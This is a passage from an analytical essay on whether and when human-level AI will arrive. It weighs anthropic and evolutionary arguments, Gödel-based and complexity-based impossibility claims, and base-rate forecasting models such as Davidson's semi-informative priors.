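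Shulman and Bostrom note that confidence in engineers must rest on something other than evolution. Someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because she already expects engineers to solve problems that blind selection could not. But Shulman and Bostrom object mainly to the argument's first step.

### A million planets

People know that intelligence evolved on Earth because they are themselves an example of it. If it had not evolved, nobody would be here to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can only reach someone in a position to observe it.

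In a hypothetical universe, a million planets have life. Intelligence appears on half of them if it is easy to evolve, and on two if it is hard.

| | If intelligence is easy | If intelligence is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with a civilisation | 500,000 | 2 |
| Chance that a randomly chosen planet has one | 50% | 0.0002% |
| Civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their own planet | All of them | All of them |

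If an alien probe landed on a random planet and found a civilisation, that would be strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the discovery is 250,000 times as likely if it does. The planet's inhabitants can't draw the same conclusion from their own existence, because they would find at least one case of evolved intelligence, their own, on either hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point with an example in which only one living planet in 10^1000 produces intelligence. The objection assumes a universe big enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even when the odds are that low. If there were only a million planets, those odds would almost certainly leave them all without intelligent life, so the fact that anybody exists would be strong evidence against them.

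What the inhabitants should conclude depends on how people ought to reason from their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. One rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. All civilisations make the same discovery on either hypothesis, so under this rule the discovery doesn't favour either one. Another rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), is to treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers, so a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in your position that it implies.

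| Who is reasoning, starting from even odds | Chance that intelligence is easy |
|---|---|
| Alien probe on a random planet | 99.9996% |
| Inhabitant who uses SSA | 50% |
| Inhabitant who uses SIA | 99.9996% |

So SIA restores the evolutionary argument in full, while under SSA the bare fact that we evolved gives it no support.

Both rules can make you uncomfortably sure of how a fair coin landed. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Before you see the number, SSA gives heads a 50 per cent chance, while SIA makes you 99 per cent sure of tails. You then learn that your number is between 1 and 10. SSA now makes you 99 per cent sure of heads, while SIA gives heads a 50 per cent chance.

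SIA becomes harder to accept as the number of possible observers grows. It implies that someone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like herself must become certain that she lives in one. In the case of one planet in 10^1000, she should stay confident that intelligence is easy even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. It is risky to base a forecast on a rule that can outweigh almost any observation. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA, but he concluded that the evolutionary argument should have "a secondary role", behind emulation.

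### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Some evidence helps the argument even under SSA, because observers were not bound to find it. Any civilisation must find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, but it might not find clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life, as we do on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have good memories, communicate by sight and use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also intelligent. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

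Suppose that tool users evolve on a separate evolutionary branch on 80 per cent of civilised planets if the path from simple nervous systems to crow-level intelligence is easy, and on 1 per cent if it is hard. Someone who starts at even odds and then learns about Betty the crow should be about 99 per cent confident that this path is easy.

This evidence covers only part of the path to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once, as far as the record shows, so their origin may have needed enormous luck. Crow brains might also work in a way that cannot scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program cannot grow into a general reasoner. The lack of a second species at the human level is less worrying, because the first species to get there tends to occupy the niche and wipe out its rivals, as humans did with all the other hominids.

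The timing of evolution is a further check. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete all n of their hard steps, the chance of having finished by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and intelligence took about 4.4 billion, or 80 per cent, of them. The share of planets completing all their steps that would finish at least this early is therefore 0.8^n.

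| Hard steps | Share of civilised planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion |

The timing thus fits well with a history of three or four lucky steps, but makes a history of a hundred very unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the same timing that there was probably at least one lucky step. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared much earlier. There is also no particular reason why its usual time should match the lifetime of a star, so it probably takes much longer in most cases. We can't tell from the dates how improbable any single step was. Robin Hanson compared the problem to picking several locks within an hour. In the rare attempts that succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years opens about as quickly as one that normally takes ten hours.

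The model gives some indication of when the lucky steps occurred. Hard steps tend to spread out over the whole period, so two of them are very unlikely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the lucky steps came early, for example in the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers don't have to repeat them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the record gives the evolutionary argument moderate support at best, and is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

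The emulation argument does not depend on how lucky evolution was, because the brain now exists and people can study it without repeating the search that produced it. A system that learns from human writing also avoids repeating that search, though it draws on the brain less directly.

### From "over one-half" to 80 or 90 per cent

Chalmers accepted both arguments, but in 2010 his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was only "somewhere over one-half". He would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also took seriously the field's long record of confident predictions followed by disappointment.

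Disagreement about whether human-level AI is possible explains little of the gap between his figure and the 80 or 90 per cent of later forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is 95 per cent sure that people could build it eventually, and 95 per cent sure that no defeater will intervene this century. The table gives how confident she must also be that they will finish by 2100, if both conditions hold, to reach a given overall figure. It does so first for a forecast that allows for defeaters and then for one that assumes there are none.

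| Forecast for 2100 | Confidence in timing needed, allowing for defeaters | Confidence in timing needed, assuming none |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 61% | 58% |
| 80% | 89% | 84% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 95% |

If she starts at 55 per cent and then becomes completely certain that human-level AI is possible, her forecast rises only to 58 per cent. A better argument from the brain or from evolution could not raise it further, because the brain shows only that human-level intelligence can exist, and evolution only that it once arose. To reach 80 per cent, she needs evidence that neither provides, about how much work remains and how fast people are getting through it.

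Some of the missing evidence has appeared since 2010. Machine learning, one of the routes Chalmers left open, has produced systems that some people already call AGI. It is now hard to claim that nobody has come close to any of the right algorithms. Someone who shared all his views in 2010 could therefore now put the probability well above one-half without having changed her mind about brains or evolution.

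## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or infeasible

Recent progress would be much weaker evidence for eventual human-level AI if a mathematical barrier separated today's systems from it. Several authors think they have found such a barrier in logic, the theory of computation or the physics of complex systems. If any of them is right, forecasters may have to lower both their forecasts for 2100 and their confidence that human-level AI will ever arrive.

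### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to handle addition and multiplication of whole numbers cannot prove every true statement about those numbers.

Gödel's proof constructs a statement, G, that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which makes G true.

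The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone could write them all down as a formal system whose theorems are the statements the machine produces as true. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement, called its Gödel sentence, that it can never produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true, so she can do something the machine can't. The same holds for any other machine.

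An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions. Lucas accepted this, but replied that the enlarged machine would have a new G. Even a machine that kept adding such statements forever would do so by some finite rule, so Gödel's method would yield another statement that it could not prove.

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove that conditional statement about itself. To assert G without that condition, one must also know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person were such a system, she couldn't prove her own consistency either, so she would have no advantage over the machine.

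Lucas knew this objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician Hartley Rogers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes his answers. Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves but treat contradictions as mistakes to correct, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept both contradictory statements and could then prove anything. He also suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true, and someone's beliefs could contain an inconsistency too deep for them to notice.

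Another objection, from Paul Benacerraf, is that even a consistent person might not know which formal system describes her, and a system as complicated as a brain might have a Gödel sentence that nobody could work out. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody would infer that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

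The physicist Roger Penrose (1990) used a version of Lucas's argument to support his view that thinking relies on physical processes no computer can properly simulate. He thinks these processes can probably arise only where current physics has an important gap. Even if Penrose is right, Chalmers's reply still holds: engineers might build the same processes into an artificial device, so the argument would rule out conventional computers but not every route to human-level AI.

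Lucas's argument is even less of a threat to the forecasts, because someone could accept everything he wrote and still expect HLMI. He granted that people could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines would outdo people at much of it. He called the question that each machine can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial". The surveys' definition of HLMI requires machines, in the plural, to do every task, and a second machine can produce the statement that the first one can't.

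The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't refute Lucas's argument, because a proof that a computer can check is a derivation in a formal system, which is what he thought machines could produce. It does show that machines can help with some of the most important problems in mathematics despite Gödel's limit.

### Is learning to act like a person too hard?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that human-level AI is possible in principle. They argue that nobody could build it in practice, because learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of time or data. They intend this argument to cover future methods as well as current ones.

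They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has access to error-free examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. The length of the situation strings is n. From these examples she must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s. The fraction is the score random choice would get, so the program only has to beat chance by a margin ε(n). Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

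Suppose each situation allows two behaviours, only one of them human, and n is 100. If the margin over chance is 1/n², the program has to be right 50.01 per cent of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², finding such a program once in 10,000 attempts is enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that it is hard, they connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the input is strings labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Like most results of this kind, it depends on the widely held but unproved belief that a large class of hard problems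 has no fast solution.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the data from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, test the resulting programs on fresh data and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't.
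5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so the supposed method can't exist.

The time needed to solve an intractable problem can grow very quickly with the size of the input. If the work doubles with each extra digit, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second needs about one second for a 60-digit input and about 40,000 years for a 100-digit input. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

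They have proved that no fast method can learn from *every* source of data that a fast process could generate, even when a short program that predicts the data exists. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that human behaviour is only one such source. The mistake is in the step that feeds the method data from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. A method could fail on that data but still learn well from human behaviour, so its failure would prove nothing about AI.

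Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that a computer can't learn even a task as easy as telling dark pictures from bright ones, because the proof doesn't depend on what the strings represent. A class of problems can be intractable even though many of the problems in it are easy, and van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

One defence is that their data can't be completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows the output of cryptographic functions, which is designed to hide any pattern and rarely resembles human behaviour.

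But people can sometimes compute cryptographic functions. Van Rooij and colleagues think that a person with pen and paper could in principle carry out any computation, which would include these functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper and the data include the steps they wrote down, or if the data include code for the same function, a machine could learn the procedure instead of guessing it from the results. If the data leave out a secret key, the machine will fail, but so would any human observer.

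Children are also evidence against the intractability claim. They learn to act like people from a fairly modest number of examples because their brains start with built-in tendencies suited to the task, called inductive biases. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved that engineers can't find suitable inductive biases for AGI, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they can.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out every route to human-level AI. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, but she has only examples of behaviour to work from, while a team that scanned a brain would have information about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Human-level AI in the forecasters' sense also has to do the work, but it doesn't have to act like a person, any more than a chess program has to choose the moves a person would.

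The results of 2026 can't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become longer. They do count against how it is applied by van Rooij and colleagues, who write that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard set for Dr. Ingenia. Language models respond to situations thousands of words long, and they produce responses a person might give far more often than picking strings at random would. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games are a different kind of evidence, because they measure success at a task, not resemblance to people.

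### Can anyone model a system as complex as the mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025; first published 2022), AI company founder Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will match the human mind. They say that computers can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can make an adequate model of a system as complex as the mind.

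Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to complex systems, including chaos, in which small initial differences grow into large ones; a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down; and parts and boundaries that change over time. The weather and the stock market are examples of such systems.

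Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely most on another of the seven, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that is equally likely to multiply a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, while a typical player loses about 5 per cent. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents.

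A machine learning model that did well on past data is guaranteed to do well on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing the distribution, so no such guarantee is available. That is true, but people have no guarantee either, and a doctor may still sensibly treat a disease that appeared after she trained.

Landgrebe and Smith think the mind is entirely physical, but they deny that a powerful enough computer could therefore simulate it. They argue that nobody has proved that computers can simulate every physical system, and that a simulation would in any case need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. This is a serious objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but hardly anyone proposes doing that.

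In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot": that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and that no mathematics ever could. Their conclusion needs the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof covers even methods nobody has thought of yet, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

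He also doubts that AI needs such good models. A self-driving car is useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it can't predict everything on the road. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, including language models. They deny that these models can capture everything the brain does, but the forecasters' definitions don't require that.

Simon makes a similar point about hurricanes. People can't predict a hurricane accurately, but they can cope with one by boarding up the windows and leaving in time. Flawed models are enough for that, and computers already supply the best ones. He adds that a program can produce a realistic hurricane without reproducing any particular storm. In the same way, an artificial mind could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone's mind.

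Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if correct, would weaken the forecasts much more than Lucas's or van Rooij's would, because it applies to both learning and brain emulation. It might still allow devices that engineers grow from living nerve cells, which Simon mentions, though few people would call those machines.

Landgrebe and Smith don't regard high test scores as evidence against their argument. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved reliably. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems, and signs that several companies' models had seen some of the answers in training. On a later test built partly from private code, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent, while similar models had scored more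 than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test was also harder, and that bad tests don't show that AGI is impossible.

Leaked answers can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no earlier proof existed. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data. A token is a word or part of a word, so any new proof is such a sequence. Taken literally, their prediction has already turned out to be wrong, even though people supplied the initial strategies for the Riemann proof.

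Their main claim, however, is about open-ended surroundings, and both mathematics and the small game worlds in which Astra did well have fixed rules. These results are little evidence of whether a machine could run a nursery or calm an angry crowd. Astra's score of 72.6 per cent on a test of ordinary computer use is more relevant. It leaves reason to doubt that machines can do such work reliably, but much less reason to think they can't do it at all.

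### How much doubt to keep

A reader who can't settle these disputes can still roughly estimate the chance that each argument rules out human-level AI by multiplying the chance that it is sound by the chance that, if sound, it would block every route. The figures below are one set of guesses, fairly generous to the critics.

| Source of doubt | Chance it is sound | Chance it blocks every route, if sound | Probability of never |
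|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, with a repaired proof | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| A barrier nobody has described yet | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 1.5% |
| Total | | | About 5% |

Adding the rows slightly overstates the total if more than one barrier could exist, but the guesses are a far larger source of error. About half of the total comes from Landgrebe and Smith's argument. If the other figures stayed the same, a reader would need to be about 35 per cent confident in that argument for the total to reach 20 per cent. The objections of Rapaport and Simon make that much confidence hard to justify. A figure of zero would also be a mistake, because someone might repair a flawed proof or find a better one.

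An estimate of 2 to 10 per cent therefore seems reasonable for the chance that human-level AI never arrives because it is impossible or hopelessly difficult. This excludes the chance that wars or bans prevent it. If a forecaster would otherwise give human-level AI an 85 per cent chance by 2100, a 5 per cent chance of such a barrier lowers her forecast to about 81 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance lowers it to about 77. She should raise her estimate of the barrier if decades of well-funded work fail.

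## From possible to likely: waiting times and base rates

Someone who puts the chance of an insuperable barrier at 5 per cent thinks human-level AI is very probably possible, but it doesn't follow that people will build it. To reach that conclusion, forecasters usually argue that people will eventually succeed if they keep trying and have some chance of success every year. Whether that is right depends on how the yearly chance changes over time.

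### When waiting is enough

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h is the same every year, the chance of T failures in a row is (1 − h)^T, which for small h is very close to exp(−hT). The chance of success within T years is therefore

P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

As T grows, P(T) approaches 1, however small h is. This takes the argument from "possible" to "almost certain eventually", but it gives little information about any particular century. The chance of arrival by 2100 is 77 per cent if the annual hazard is 2 per cent, but 7 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Even at the lower hazard, arrival within 5,000 years is more than 99 per cent likely.

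If the hazard changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces hT in the formula. Arrival is certain in the long run only if that sum grows without limit. If the hazard starts at 2 per cent and shrinks by 5 per cent a year, to 1.9 per cent, then 1.805 per cent, and so on, the rates add up to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, over infinitely many years. The probability that human-level AI ever arrives is then 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33 per cent, even though there is some chance of success every year.

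A hazard can also fall slowly enough for arrival to remain certain. A rate of 1/(50 + t) after t years is one example.

| Hazard rate | By 2100 | Within 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2% | 77% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Constant at 0.1% | 7% | 39% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, falls as 1/(50 + t) | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks by 5% a year | 32% | 33% | 33% |

The chance of reaching human-level AI in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, might shrink quickly if researchers try their best ideas first, or if funders and students leave the field after a run of disappointments. It might rise if better computers let researchers test more ideas. A permanent ban would reduce it to zero. Confidence that human-level AI will eventually arrive therefore requires beliefs about future effort as well as a belief that the goal is possible.

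### Several routes

A second argument is that researchers need only one approach to work. They could enlarge today's models, invent a different way for machines to learn, copy the brain, or simulate evolution. If each of these four routes had a 40 per cent chance of success by 2100, and the routes were independent, the chance that all four fail would be 0.6^4, or about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds would therefore be about 87 per cent, even though each route on its own would probably fail.

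The weak point is the assumption that the four routes are independent. All four need a lot of computing power, and a strict treaty would probably close them all. If there is a 25 per cent chance of an obstacle that blocks every route, each route needs a 53 per cent chance without the obstacle to keep its overall chance at 40 per cent.

| Routes, each with a 40% chance | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, with a 25% chance of a shared obstacle |
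|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 4 | 87% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 75% |

With a possible shared obstacle, adding routes can't raise the total chance of success above 75 per cent. The failure of one route also raises the chance that the obstacle exists from 25 to 42 per cent, which lowers the chance that any other given route succeeds from 40 to 31 per cent. The argument is still a good reason not to base a forecast on one technique, but it can't justify a figure close to 100 per cent unless the forecaster also thinks shared obstacles are very unlikely.

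### Estimating the hazard from past failures

Both arguments need numbers that nobody can measure directly. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to find reasonable values without looking at what AI systems can do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He defined AGI as one or more programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

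His starting point was a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past n days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The resulting probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the proportion of sunrises after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record.

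For AI, each year since 1956 is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success within the next m years is

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020, which gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If we set aside claims that AGI is already here and count 70 failed years from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 1 − 71/145, or 51 per cent. The result is close to even because the rule gives roughly even odds of success over a future period as long as the past one, and the 74 years to 2100 are slightly more than the 70 since 1956.

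Davidson rejected this calculation because it makes AGI too likely in the early years. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success, so someone applying it in 1956 with one-year trials would have put the probability of AGI at 50 per cent within a year and 91 per cent within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years and 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

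### Choosing a first-year chance

His remedy was to replace the 50 per cent with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is then 1/(N + n), and the chance within m years is

1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies even odds of success within the first 299 years. After 70 years without success, the annual chance has fallen only to 1 in 370, and the chance of success by 2100 is 1 − 369/443, or 17 per cent.

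Davidson looked for a sensible value of N in the history of other projects:

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggested |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 |
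| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He considered the first comparison the most informative. He listed 11 major achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. In replies to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced his work, he acknowledged that the list omitted the many projects that failed. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

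One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated explanation of the model, objected that there is no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. The objection is partly answerable, because a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is equivalent to even odds of success within about 300 years. Anyone who can judge how long such a project usually takes can therefore choose the probability without picturing a first trial. But that judgement is still largely a guess, and a different guess changes the forecast severalfold.

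AGI might also require many separate achievements, which would make success in 1957 far less likely than success in 1990. Davidson modelled this by splitting AGI into independent parts while holding the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two parts and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because lowering the probability in the early years meant raising it in later ones to keep the same total.

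The start date matters more when the first-year chance is high. If that chance is 1 in 100, the chance by 2036 is 8.9 per cent when the count begins in 1956, and 12 per cent when it begins in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. It falls to 0.22 per cent when the count begins in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then. This figure treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a modern one. When Davidson weighted early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, they amounted to 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 came to 4 or 5 per cent.

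These results weaken the familiar sceptical argument that decades of failure show AGI to be remote. If the annual chance of success started at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure hardly lower it. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 5 per cent must either have believed from the start that the task would probably take many centuries or have evidence about the technology itself.

The calculation doesn't help confident forecasters either. After 70 failed years, it gives at most a 51 per cent chance of success by 2100, however high the first-year chance. A forecaster using yearly trials could reach 80 per cent by assuming the same chance of success every year, about 2.2 per cent, but she would have to be so sure of that rate that 70 failures would not lower it. She could instead start the count much later. Laplace's rule gives 83 per cent if serious work began in 2012, but it also implies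 that the chance of success in 2013 was 50 per cent.

### Adding a probability of never

Every version so far assumes that AGI will arrive if people keep increasing their efforts without limit. A forecaster can drop that assumption by reserving some probability for "never" and adjusting it as the failures accumulate. Davidson illustrates the adjustment with a red button whose behaviour depends on a hidden coin flip. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80 per cent chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1 per cent chance. If you press once and hear nothing, your credence in heads should fall from 50 to 17 per cent, because silence is much more likely after tails.

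Seventy years without AGI are like seventy silent presses. Give "never" a prior probability of 20 per cent, meaning the probability before any trial. If AGI can never arrive, 70 failures were certain. If it can, Laplace's rule gave those failures a chance of only 1 in 71. The probability of never is now

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 1/71) = 95%

That leaves a 5 per cent chance that AGI ever arrives, and about half of that falls before 2100, so the forecast for 2100 drops from 51 to about 3 per cent. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 300, the 70 failures had a probability of 299/369, or 81 per cent, so they raise the probability that AGI never arrives only from 20 to 24 per cent. The forecast for 2100 then drops from 17 to 13 per cent.

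| First-year chance | By 2100, if "never" has no probability | Probability of never after 70 failures, starting from 20% | By 2100, with that probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% | 95% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 69% | 15% |
| 1 in 50 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 24% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 21% | 5% |

The last column rises and then falls. Someone who expected AGI to be easy has more reason to conclude from the failures that it is impossible, so greater optimism in 1956 can lead to a lower forecast today. Davidson takes this as a reason to avoid high first-year chances. The 95 per cent in the top row comes from Laplace's extreme early optimism and is not evidence that AGI is impossible.

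The forecast also depends on the prior probability of "never". If that starts at 5 per cent instead of 20, the forecasts for 2100 are 11 per cent with Laplace's rule and 16 per cent with 1 in 300. Across all these choices, the same record of 70 failed years gives forecasts from 3 to 51 per cent. Base rates alone do not yield 80 per cent, and the result depends heavily on what the forecaster believed before counting the failures.

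### Counting effort instead of years

A strong reply is that trials should be measured by effort rather than calendar years. In 1957, a handful of researchers worked on AI with primitive computers, and far more research and computation now takes place each year. If success depends on effort, the coming decades could contain many more trials than the past seven decades did.

Davidson therefore defined a trial in two other ways. In one, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He chose percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI needs. Doubling the total then counts as about 70 trials, whether it goes from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

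The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figure nearly quadruples from the first row to the last. However, rapid growth means that more trials have already failed. In one of Davidson's more aggressive versions based on computing power, a 20 per cent prior that human-level AI will never arrive rises to 50 per cent by 2020, which halves the chance of its arriving by 2036 from 22 to 11 per cent.

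His overall estimate gave initial weights of 30 per cent to each of the three kinds of trial and 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. It put the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. With inputs he considered extreme, the estimates ranged from 1 to 18 per cent for 2036 and from 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. The 20 per cent therefore already accounts for the reply about effort, but only with the growth he expected in 2021. For example, he assumed that spending on the largest system would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop rising.

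Tying success to growth also weakens the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, because growth can end. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI that someone in 1956 should have expected if the number of researchers grew by 4.3 per cent a year until 2100 and then stayed constant. It was 33 per cent within 150 years, 42 per cent within 600 years and only 59 per cent within 1.2 million years. Once the number of researchers stops growing, each further 1 per cent increase in accumulated work takes longer than the last. The probability still approaches 100 per cent over unlimited time, but too slowly to help forecasters.

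Davidson meant the 20 per cent chance of AGI as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about what AI systems can do, which his isolated observer lacks. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used it this way in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes. He concluded from it that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because the history of AI is short and investment is growing fast. His own forecast, a chance of about two in three by 2100, relied mainly on estimates of the computing power that such a system would need.

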